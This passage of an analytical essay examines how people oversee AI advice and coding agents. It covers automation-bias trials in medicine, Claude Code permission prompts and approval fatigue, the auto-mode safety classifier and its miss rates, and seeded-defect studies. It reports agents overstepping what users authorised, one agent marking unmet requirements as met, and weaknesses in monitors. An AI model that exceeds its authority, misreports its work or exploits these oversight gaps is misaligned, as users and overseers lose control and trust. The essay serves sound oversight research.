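The final score can't show this ability. A doctor who switched blindly in 80% of disagreements would have an RAIR of 80% and an RSR of 20%, but would also be expected to finish with 78 right answers (58, plus 17.6 of the 22, plus 2.4 of the 12).

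The three wards can be scored in the same way if the order counts as the first answer and an important alert counts as right advice. Ward A gets 100% on both measures. Ward B has an RAIR of 20% and an RSR of 100%, because its doctors override every unimportant alert but also 80% of the important ones. Ward C has an RAIR of 10% and an RSR of 90%. These add up to 100%, which reveals the random clicking that override appropriateness did not show.

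*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that reliance cannot be inferred when the first answer and the advice agree, because the person might have kept that answer without the advice. In the example, that leaves 34 informative cases out of 100. With so few cases, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, running from 31% to 69% for the RAIR and from 47% to 91% for the RSR. The formulas also count any switch to the right answer as reliance on the AI, even if the doctor reread the notes and spotted the mistake unaided.

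Researchers have not settled on these two measures either. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how studies measure reliance, describes three main views of the subject and limited research on whether they are valid across domains. The labels also differ. Switching from a wrong answer to the AI's right one is "correct AI reliance" in one scheme and "beneficial over-reliance" in another.

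### Doctors who received wrong advice on purpose

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. It is hard to study in ordinary practice because nobody knows in advance which recommendations are wrong, so experimenters insert errors deliberately.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. In it, 44 physicians each diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations along with their usual resources. Half received unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know which version each participant had received scored the reasoning, including the range of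 diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them and the proposed next steps.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in 3 of 6 cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These differences are averages over all six cases, three of which had sound advice in both groups. If the harm was limited to the other three, it was about twice as large there, at roughly 29 points for the top diagnosis on the raw figures or 37 on the adjusted ones. The harm was presumably larger still for the doctors who read the wrong advice, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

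That is a big effect, but some of it may not be automation bias, because the comparison group received correct advice rather than no advice. Suppose these doctors would have diagnosed 75% of the three altered cases correctly unaided and 90% with correct advice. Doctors who recognized the wrong advice and ignored it would still score 15 percentage points below the comparison group on average, because they had no useful help. The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?*, promised a method that "precisely quantifies automation bias". To do that, the trial would have needed a group without AI, or a first answer from each doctor before the advice appeared.

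The study also can't show whether training works, because it had no untrained group for comparison. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. The course did not fully protect them, but it may have helped a lot or not at all.

Experience seems to help clinicians somewhat in resisting wrong computer advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms for signs of cancer. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting the ratings, but the researchers had made the suggestions up. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very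 experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. A real product would probably be wrong less often, which might make its users less wary of each mistake.

Some evidence suggests that warnings help. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each case. The ratings were averages from three language models of different families. Physicians who saw these warnings scored 7.6 points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the others, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

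That is about half of the 14-point loss in the earlier trial, though the two studies used different doctors and different versions of ChatGPT. The true benefit could be small, because the interval comes close to zero. The physicians saw the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it is unclear which helped. Such warnings may also help less in practice, because the researchers planted these errors, and another model has a good chance of catching a planted error. A case confusing enough to mislead ChatGPT by itself may mislead the other three models too, and the light would then be green next to a wrong diagnosis.

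A warning is useful only if it makes doctors more sceptical of wrong advice than of right advice. A single score across all six cases does not show whether they also came to doubt the three sound recommendations. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), for example, an experiment on AI advice based on several kinds of data, adding written explanations to the advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations' effect on how often participants followed the advice was not measurably different for right and wrong advice. When most advice is right, following it more often improves the score even if the person is no better at spotting errors.

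### The answer nobody wrote down

In ordinary practice, a doctor who consults a chatbot about a diagnosis leaves a record of the final diagnosis and perhaps of the conversation, but usually not of what the doctor thought beforehand. If the final diagnosis matches the advice, an assessor can't tell from the chart whether the advice changed the doctor's mind, and so can't calculate RAIR or RSR.

Asking clinicians for their own answer first fixes this but changes what is being measured. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, clinicians who saw an AI's suggestion before forming their own judgement were noticeably more likely to defer to it, particularly when it came with a language model's explanation. An experiment that makes clinicians answer first may therefore overstate how firmly they would resist wrong advice in normal practice, where the advice is often already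 on the screen. Hospitals could routinely ask for a provisional diagnosis before showing the AI's advice, since this may protect against automation bias.

A clinic could reduce the effort by asking for a first answer in only a random sample of consultations, but the sample would have to be large. In the 100-case example, only 12 cases counted towards relative self-reliance. Estimating a value near 75% to within 10 percentage points takes about 72 such cases, and so about 600 first answers. A clinic that asked in one consultation out of ten would need about 6,000 consultations, or more if some patients never received a confirmed diagnosis to check the answers against.

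## Users approving and interrupting a coding agent

A coding agent edits files and runs commands itself, so a programmer has to act to stop it, whereas a clinician can reject a computer's advice by not following it. Anthropic has published detailed figures on how often users stop its coding agent, Claude Code.

### How a session runs

Suppose a user asks the agent to fix a failing test:

1. The user types the request, and the agent's turn begins.
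2. The agent makes tool calls. Each is a single operation, such as reading a file, running a command or fetching a web page.
3. Before some tool calls, the software shows a permission prompt, and the user approves or denies the operation. The user can also tell the software to stop asking about operations of that kind.
4. The user can interrupt at any point, to correct the agent or to take over.
5. The agent can pause to ask a question, such as which of two fixes the user prefers.
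6. The turn ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. The user's next message starts another turn.

A permission prompt hands the user one decision, while an interruption hands back the whole task. How many prompts a user sees depends on the permission mode. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists six, of which these four matter most here:

| Mode | What runs without a prompt |
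|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files in the working folder, and some other actions |
| Accept edits | The same, plus file edits and common commands such as moving and copying files |
| Auto | Nearly everything, but a second AI model checks the riskier actions |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything, without that check |

Manual was the default until August 2026, when Anthropic began switching users to auto mode.

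### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) draws on millions of interactions with the company's models. The Claude Code data are the most useful for judging sessions because Anthropic can follow each session from start to finish. It sees only separate tool calls from agents that other companies build on its models.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
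| Typical (median) turn length | About 45 seconds |
| Turn length exceeded by one turn in 1,000 | Under 25 minutes in early October 2025, over 45 minutes in January 2026 |
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% for users with fewer than 50 sessions, over 40% by 750 sessions |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% for users with around 10 sessions, about 9% for experienced users |

Turn length is the time from when the agent starts working until it stops for any reason. It is a rough measure of the agent's independence, because a faster model finishes the same work sooner, and a user may watch all of a 45-minute turn or none of it. The longest turns also became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling.

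The agent paused to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and the gap widened as tasks became more complex. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were to get approval for an action. Anthropic suggests that the agent has some sense of its own uncertainty, but acknowledges that the agent may ask needless questions or stop at the wrong moments. To check this, an assessor would need to know how often the agent made mistakes when it did not ask.

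The study is also limited because it covers one company's products and because Claude itself classified the tasks and the reasons for stopping. Coding is also unusually easy to supervise, since a user can run the code and see whether it works. The results may not carry over to an agent that handles legal or financial work.

### More interruptions, for better or worse

Experienced users approve individual actions less often and interrupt more often. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from checking each step to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong. The figures would also fit users who have stopped paying attention. These users would turn off the approval prompts because they find them annoying, more would go wrong as a result, and they would interrupt when a problem became too obvious to miss.

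The rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% of turns also does not establish that users intervene more as they gain experience. A new user who denies a bad command at the prompt has no need to interrupt. If new users deny six commands and interrupt five times per 100 turns, they intervene more than experienced users who interrupt nine times and see no prompts. Longer turns also give users more time to interrupt. If a new user's turns average one minute and an experienced user's average two, the new user interrupts once per 20 minutes of the agent's work and the experienced user once per 22. Finally, users who reach 750 sessions liked the product enough to keep using it, so they may have differed from other users from the start.

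Knowing what share of interruptions prevented an error would help to separate the two readings, but it would not be enough. Here are three invented users who each interrupt 90 of 1,000 turns:

| | User A | User B | User C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors that needed an interruption | 100 | 100 | 350 |
| Interruptions that prevented an error | 70 | 20 | 70 |
| Other interruptions | 20 | 70 | 20 |
| Errors missed | 30 | 80 | 280 |
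| Share of interruptions that prevented an error | 78% | 22% | 78% |
| Share of errors caught | 70% | 20% | 20% |

User A monitors well. User B mostly interrupts for reasons other than errors, such as impatience. User C's interruptions are as well chosen as User A's, but User C misses four out of five errors. An assessor can discover this only by having someone judge the uninterrupted turns.

In 32% of the interruptions Anthropic analyzed, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In other cases, the user already had enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their mind about the task. If the 32% applies to experienced users, they interrupt to correct or inform the agent in about 3% of turns. The number of errors they let through is unknown.

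### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue sets in when people have answered so many permission prompts that they stop paying attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the agent's plans for whole tasks. Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that many users approve individual commands by reflex. That is plausible, but a plan also gives users more to disagree with, and they may reject one only because they prefer another approach.

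*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts show a raw command on a single line, which gives the user very little information for deciding whether to approve it. For example, *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes a prompt for running a setup script. The command looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. Sometimes even the full command would not be enough, because the information needed to judge an action may be elsewhere, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out. Sending a file may be harmless unless the agent copied customer data into it ten steps earlier.

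Many users turn approval prompts off. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had allowed actions to run without a prompt, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, so a few had both problems. Because the paper examined only reports of failures, it does not show how often automatic approval leads to one.

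A log of approvals does not record why the user approved an action. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they decide on permissions for *Let the Agent Do It?*. They advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since the user may be tired. Denials are ambiguous too, because a user may object to one command or to the agent's entire approach.

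### What an approval rate leaves out

A 97% approval rate is as hard to interpret as a high override rate on a hospital ward. Suppose four users each answer 10,000 prompts and deny 300:

| | Dangerous actions requested | Dangerous actions denied | Harmless actions denied | Dangerous share of approved actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful user, good agent | 100 | 100 | 200 | 0% |
| Careless user, good agent | 100 | 14 | 286 | 0.9% |
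| Careful user, reckless agent | 300 | 300 | 0 | 0% |
| User who denies at random, reckless agent | 300 | 9 | 291 | 3.0% |

All four approve 97%. The last column is the one that matters, and calculating it requires someone to judge the approved actions independently.

The approval rate might barely change even if users became much more vigilant. If the careless user caught all 100 dangerous actions while still denying 286 harmless ones, the approval rate would fall only from 97% to 96.1%. It would fall even less if dangerous actions were rarer.

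### Planting a dangerous command

Anthropic commissioned an experiment that avoids this problem. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but were not told which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, but approving it did no harm.

The testers denied the command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. About 17% of those who saw it early in a session denied it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

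That is strong evidence that people miss dangerous commands, but the decline is weaker evidence of fatigue. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the two percentages come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start. The overall catch rate may also underestimate how often people catch dangerous commands in ordinary work, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing of their own at risk.

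People can do much better in other conditions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of these seven and only 6% of the actions that the task required, which gives a signal-detection sensitivity (d′) of about 1.8. If Anthropic's testers denied harmless prompts at the 3% rate at which ordinary users deny prompts in general, their d′ was only about 0.8.

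Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, the session was short, and more than a third of the actions were overreach. A person who has just found one problem is more likely to look for another. Dangerous commands are presumably much rarer in real coding sessions, so the 60% is probably too optimistic for those sessions.

Another group in Yan's study set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money. They saw fewer prompts, an average of 10.9 instead of 18, but approved more of the overreach actions they were asked about (67%, compared with 40% in the group asked to approve every action). They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most of the decisions for later. Setting rules may have made them feel that they had already dealt with the risk. However, Yan recruited some of this group separately, so the comparison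 is not fully randomised.

### The model that now decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) explains that in auto mode, a classifier, which is a separate AI model, decides whether an action may go ahead. Reading files and editing them inside the project folder usually need no check, because reading changes nothing and the edits are easy to review and undo. Most other actions go to the classifier. A quick first pass errs towards blocking, and anything it flags gets a second, more careful check.

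The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decisions. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually tries a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user for approval.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Real actions that exceeded what the user had authorised (March) | Missed 17% of 52 |
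| Harmless actions by Anthropic staff (March) | Blocked 0.4% of 10,000 |
| The commands planted in the testers' sessions (August) | Missed 11% of 1,053 |
| Artificial attacks by the safety company Apollo Research (August) | Missed 7%, down from 12% before improvements |

The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 9% to 30%, but those cases were the most realistic. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to the agent overwriting the project's history.

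Because dangerous actions are rare, most blocks may be mistakes even with a false-alarm rate of 0.4%. If 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous, a classifier that catches 89% of them blocks about 9 dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones. This is tolerable because the agent usually only has to try again after a needless block.

Testers would have added little to the classifier's detection of planted commands. The classifier blocked 937 of them, including 137 of the 143 that testers denied. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943, raising the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

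These results come from tests that Anthropic ran or commissioned. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts. But he wants more independent confirmation, and notes that 11% of the planted commands would still have gone through. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test where auto mode did far worse, missing 81% of the risky actions across 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks. Many of the missed actions were file edits, which the classifier does not check. The article cites Anthropic's March figures, so the test probably involved an earlier version of auto mode.

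In real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic also found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the difference may partly reflect the work they were doing, as those doing risky work may have preferred manual approval. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

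### Should a person approve every action?

In its February study, Anthropic argued against requiring a person to approve every action, because such rules would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It thinks what matters is whether people can monitor the agent and step in. Its best evidence is the test with planted commands, in which nearly seven out of eight testers approved something clearly dangerous.

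*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires and concludes that more prompts can even make a session less safe, although it did not test the model on people. Anthropic's figures can illustrate the idea. If an agent requests 500 actions, 10 of them dangerous, a reviewer who sees all 500 and catches 5% of the dangerous ones stops 0.5 on average. If a filter sends the reviewer only 20 actions, including 8 of the dangerous ones, a fresher reviewer who catches 17% of those stops about 1.4. The filter has to block the other 480 actions or be right to let them through, and the two dangerous ones it misses run without review.

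*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is more pessimistic about the person's role. It argues that people who hand work to an agent get less practice at that work, lose track of what the agent is doing and become worse at judging it. They are then least prepared to intervene when it matters most. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983. As more recent evidence, the paper cites experienced developers who assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests.

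The paper also warns of a feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, tired users will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, which will make the next agent harder to oversee.

The paper disputes the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. It argues that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. The distinction is fair, but much of the paper's evidence comes from people's own accounts or from other tasks, including a study of brain activity during essay writing. This evidence does not establish that months of using a coding agent make a programmer worse at overseeing one.

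A randomised trial from October 2026 supports the paper's concern about judgement, though it did not test for lost skills. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 professional analysts work through a dataset with a coding agent. For each of several decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The analysts chose that option 86% of the time, and only 15% mentioned the agent when they later explained their choices. Choosing the agent's option was not a mistake, but a user who adopts the agent's view of a problem is unlikely to interrupt it for acting on that view, and the log will contain no sign of disagreement.

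Neither side asks for approval of every action. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends limiting what agents may do without permission, grouping related changes for review and saving people's attention for decisions that need it. The two sides disagree about whether people who stop approving actions will still be able to intervene well.

Anthropic is right about mandatory approval, at least for prompts like the ones it tested. Its case that monitoring works is much weaker, because it relies largely on the rise in interruptions, which inattentive users could also cause. The planted-command experiment tested people answering prompts, but most Claude Code users now start in a mode that shows few prompts.

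One of the paper's proposals is to test monitoring by planting known errors in the agent's work and recording whether the user catches them. An employer could also check whether review times shrink as the agent's work becomes more complex. The paper acknowledges that this is workplace surveillance and that people may start trying to improve their scores instead of their oversight. A useful version would follow the same users in auto mode for six months and plant harmless imitations of dangerous actions at random points. If the share of these actions that users interrupted in time held steady, that would support Anthropic's reading of its February figures.

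## Programmers checking an agent's code in a laboratory

Planting an error in an agent's work shows whether a user catches it, but not how the user came to miss it. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) investigated this by giving 36 programmers a coding agent whose work was sometimes wrong and recording their prompts, test runs, keystrokes, eye movements and heart activity. The researchers had first interviewed 12 regular users of AI, several of whom had not noticed that they had stopped checking its work until something went wrong. One recalled that a citation to a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it".

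### Hidden and visible faults

Each participant did six short Python tasks, in each of which the agent wrote one function, such as one that adds up what a member owes. The participant could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The function had to pass a set of automatic checks before the participant could hand it in. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement.

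The agent's first version was one of three kinds, and each participant got two of each:

- Correct code, which passed the checks.
- Code with a silent defect, which was wrong but still passed.
- Code with a visible failure, which was wrong and failed the checks, with a comment that pointed to the problem.

In the billing task, for example, the silent defect was that the code ignored refunds, so a member who was charged $50 and then refunded $50 would still appear to owe $50. Anyone who tested a charge followed by a refund would see the mistake, but rerunning the example supplied with the task might not reveal it.

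Participants did the tasks in two rounds of three, with one task of each kind per round. The order of the kinds varied between participants, but each participant had the same order in both rounds. After the first round, participants saw the results for their three solutions.

### Three measures of oversight

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three meanings of "oversight". Perceived oversight is the participant's own assessment. After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the solution met all the requirements and how thoroughly they had checked it. Behavioural oversight is checking that an observer can see, such as reopening the requirements or running a new test. Effective oversight is whether the participant fixed the silent defect.

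Behavioural oversight looked excellent. In 65 of the 71 silent-defect tasks with a recorded outcome (92%), participants did some checking beyond what the study required. Yet they fixed only 28 of the 71 defects (39%). The other measures separated success from failure to very different degrees:

| Average per task | Defect fixed (28) | Defect not fixed (43) |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence, 1–5 | 4.25 | 4.05 |
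| Thoroughness, 1–5 | 4.14 | 3.49 |
| Time spent | 10.8 minutes | 5.8 minutes |
| Share of time without typing | 62% | 43% |

Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were useful mainly for comparing one person's checks with each other. The 16 participants who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated their thoroughness 0.93 points higher, on average, for the one they fixed. But participants who generally gave themselves high ratings did not check more than the others. An assessor therefore can't learn much from a rating of 4 without knowing how that person usually rates themselves.

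Participants took nearly twice as long on the defects they fixed as on those they didn't, though some of that time went on making the repair rather than checking. Multiplying the averages in the table suggests that they spent about 6.7 minutes of a successful task not typing, compared with 2.5 minutes of an unsuccessful one, which accounts for roughly four of the five extra minutes. Typing speed, deletions and cursor movement did not distinguish successful tasks from unsuccessful ones. Because participants spent more time not typing when they succeeded, keystrokes would have been a misleading measure of diligence. They probably used the pauses to read the code and think about what could go wrong with it, although a log cannot distinguish this from inattention.

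### Where the checking broke down

The researchers traced each silent-defect task to the point where the participant's checking stopped short. The 43 failures divide like this:

| What the participant did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked in a generic way, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
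| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

A reminder to check the code would target the first six. In 28 other tasks, the participant was already checking but needed to know what to look for. The five who produced the evidence but misread it needed something different, perhaps a habit of writing down the expected output before running a test.

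This classification relied partly on judgement. One researcher coded the participants' messages and tests. A second independently coded about a quarter of them and agreed with the first 75% of the time.

Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. They were no more likely to do extra checking in the second round, but they recognised the defect in 54% of tasks, up from 31%. Some of this improvement may be ordinary learning. Many participants had also seen from the first round's results that code could pass the checks and still be wrong, and one said he began to suspect "a trap in the questions".

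Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

### A calibration calculation

Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 for 34 of the 43 unsuccessful tasks (79%). Even if they did the same for all 28 successful tasks, only 28 of the 62 high-confidence solutions (45%) would have been correct.

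To measure calibration, the ratings have to become probabilities. Suppose that 1 means 0%, 5 means 100% and the steps between are equal. The average rating on silent-defect tasks was 4.13, which gives

$$\frac{4.13 - 1}{4} \approx 78\%,$$

while the actual success rate was 39%. The participants were overconfident by 39 percentage points. The reliability component of the Brier score cannot be lower than the square of that average gap, which is about 0.15. The reviewer in the first section's example scored 0.027. The conversion is a guess, but a more cautious one, in which 1 means 10% and 5 means 90%, still leaves a gap of 33 points.

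These were only the tasks with silent defects. If the participants finished the other 143 tasks with correct code, they were right in 171 of 214, or 80%. Someone who was 78% sure of every solution would then be almost perfectly calibrated over the whole session. On that assumption, the participants' general level of confidence was reasonable, but it hardly fell when the code was wrong. On the same scale, they were 81% confident when they had fixed the defect and 76% when they had not.

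It also means that a calibration score from a test like this depends on how many faults the researchers plant, so two studies with equally perceptive participants could report very different amounts of overconfidence.

Other experiments have also found only a weak link between confidence and being right. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026), 86 Python programmers judged assertions, which are short lines of code stating what must be true of a function's output. They recognised 74% of the correct assertions as correct but only 49% of the incorrect ones as incorrect, and their confidence was about 4 out of 5 for both. If rejecting an incorrect assertion counts as a hit and rejecting a correct one as a false alarm, d′ is about 0.6, which is poor. Plain English explanations did not help overall, and low-quality ones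 made the programmers more confident than no explanation did.

A better display may not solve the problem either. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a technology company judged an agent's answers to research questions. Half the answers were wrong. A new interface listed each question's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. Accuracy was 77% with the new interface and 73% without it, a difference too small to mean much with 12 people. But when participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the old one. The green ticks beside the requirements may have reassured them, since a tick appeared whenever the agent had recorded a requirement as met, even if it had not met it.

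This experiment does not support using time spent as a sign of good checking. With the old interface, participants spent 271 seconds on the errors they caught and 252 on those they missed. However, they had a soft limit of five minutes, which left little room for large differences in time.

### Eyes, hearts and workload

Dissanayake and colleagues used smart glasses to track participants' gaze. Participants made 147 fixations (moments when the eye rests on one spot) a minute in the tasks where they fixed the defect and 167 in those where they did not. But the 16 participants who fixed one defect and missed the other made about 7 more fixations a minute in the successful task. The lower overall rate in successful tasks therefore probably reflects differences between people. Perhaps those who were better at finding defects also tended to move their eyes less. An alarm triggered by a high fixation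 rate would then mostly go off for certain people, whether or not they were paying attention.

The heart measures were even less helpful. The signal from the glasses was too noisy to use. A watch gave usable heart and breathing data, but these did not reliably differ between correct and defective code, or between defects that participants fixed and those they missed. The watch data did show participants becoming calmer over the session, presumably because they got used to the laboratory.

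After every task, participants also filled in the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire for rating how demanding a task is. The paper doesn't report the results. Two other studies show why such ratings are hard to interpret.

In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, White, Rose and colleagues (2026) had 20 computer science students read code with and without a chatbot. A small motor on each student's arm or shoulder vibrated every few seconds, and the student pressed a button in response. People respond more slowly when their minds are busy, and the students responded 11.2% more slowly with the chatbot. Their ratings of their own workload (NASA-TLX) did not change, so they apparently did not notice the extra load.

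A low workload rating can also mean that someone is not checking much. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* describes an experiment in which groups of 20 people approved or denied an agent's requests, half of which were unsafe. The group with an ordinary approval prompt rated its workload at 27 out of 100 and approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Another group, which also saw the user's original instructions and how the agent's earlier steps led to the request, rated its workload at 43 and approved 24%. Designers who chose the interface that people found easiest would have let through more than twice as many unsafe requests.

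### After a visible failure

Dissanayake and colleagues found signs that an obvious mistake by the agent makes people more careful, but only for the next task. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9.1%) when one task with correct code came in between. A single success may be enough to restore people's trust in the agent.

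The evidence for this is thin. The 11 cases come from six people, and the 95% confidence interval for their success rate runs from 2% to 38%. The interval for the other group runs from 31% to 69%, so the two overlap. If participants had fixed one more of the 11, the rate would have doubled to 18%. In a simple test that treats the tasks as independent, the probability of a difference at least that large arising by chance would have risen from under 3% to about 14%. The paper's totals also differ by one. Elsewhere it reports that participants fixed 40% of the 35 silent defects that followed a visible failure in the same round, which would be 14, but the counts for the two groups, 12 and 1, add up to 13.

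Fatigue or task difficulty could also explain the difference between the groups. All six people in the smaller group got the silent defect in the last task of the round, when they may have been tired. Participants fixed the defect in 75% of the billing tasks, but in only 8% of the tasks where the code wrongly merged back-to-back classes in a timetable. The difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty, but they describe the result as suggestive, which seems right.

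They also compared silent defects that came before and after the visible failure in the same round, and found almost no difference (39% and 40%). This is a weak test of whether failures make people more careful, because half of the "before" cases were in the second round, after every participant had encountered a visible failure in the first.

### Planting faults as a general method

Seeding means planting known faults in otherwise sound work and counting how many the reviewer finds. Its great advantage is that researchers know which faults are present, which they don't in ordinary work.

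*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) proposes regularly testing reviewers in organisations that rely on people to check automated work. The test cases should be new to the reviewers, and someone independent should have established which are faulty. Reviewers should take the test with and without their usual automated checker. The difference in scores shows how much the checker contributes, and the score without it shows how well reviewers would do if it failed.

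The test also needs plenty of correct work, so that it measures false alarms as well as misses. Dissanayake and colleagues' definition of effective oversight doesn't count false alarms, so a participant who rewrote every function from scratch, including the correct ones, could get a perfect score. Peh and colleagues suggest including true but surprising statements, which a participant who was suspicious but didn't check would wrongly reject.

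Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, tested seeding in an everyday tool. Their code editor suggested one line at a time to 55 students and occasionally inserted a wrong one, such as a line that counted down when the student needed to count up. Students who accepted more suggestions with the tab key failed more of these tests, with a correlation of 0.73. But acceptance rate is a weaker warning sign than this correlation suggests, because the correlation would be high even if no student could tell good suggestions from bad. A student who accepts 80% of suggestions without reading them will accept about 80% of the wrong ones, and one who accepts 10% will accept about 10%.

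Measuring one person's performance with seeded defects takes many cases. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, 6 participants fixed both silent defects, 16 fixed one and 14 fixed none. If every participant had had the same 39% chance of fixing each defect, the expected numbers would have been about 6, 17 and 13. The participants surely differed in ability, but two defects each were not enough to show who was better. Gan and Gan calculate that 100 faulty and 100 correct cases would typically be enough to estimate a reviewer's d′ to within about 0.5 either way.

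### How planted faults change vigilance

A test with many planted faults can make people look more vigilant than they are. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, four of the six tasks began with faulty code. Even among the first versions that passed the checks, half were wrong.

People searching for something are more likely to miss it when it is rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an early experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) notes that the real rate is well below 1% in cancer screening and airport baggage checks. Reviewing code differs from these visual searches, but programmers probably also miss a larger share of errors when an agent is nearly always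 right.

Signal detection theory explains part of the effect as a change of threshold. Take a reviewer with a d′ of 2:

| | Threshold (c) | Faults caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a test where half the cases are faulty | 0 | 84% | 16% |
| In ordinary work, where faults are rare | 1 | 50% | 2% |

The rows differ only in the threshold, and a higher threshold is sensible when faults are rare. The catch rate in practice would therefore be much lower than the 84% measured in the test. d′ carries over to practice better than the catch rate, so it is the better figure to report, together with the threshold. The d′ from the test may still be too high if people also look less carefully when they expect to find nothing.

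Airports use planted faults partly to counteract this. Software inserts stored X-ray images of weapons into images of real bags, which makes threats less rare and gives screeners feedback. Some of the inserted images look unrealistic, so it is unclear how well the scores reflect a screener's ability to find real weapons.

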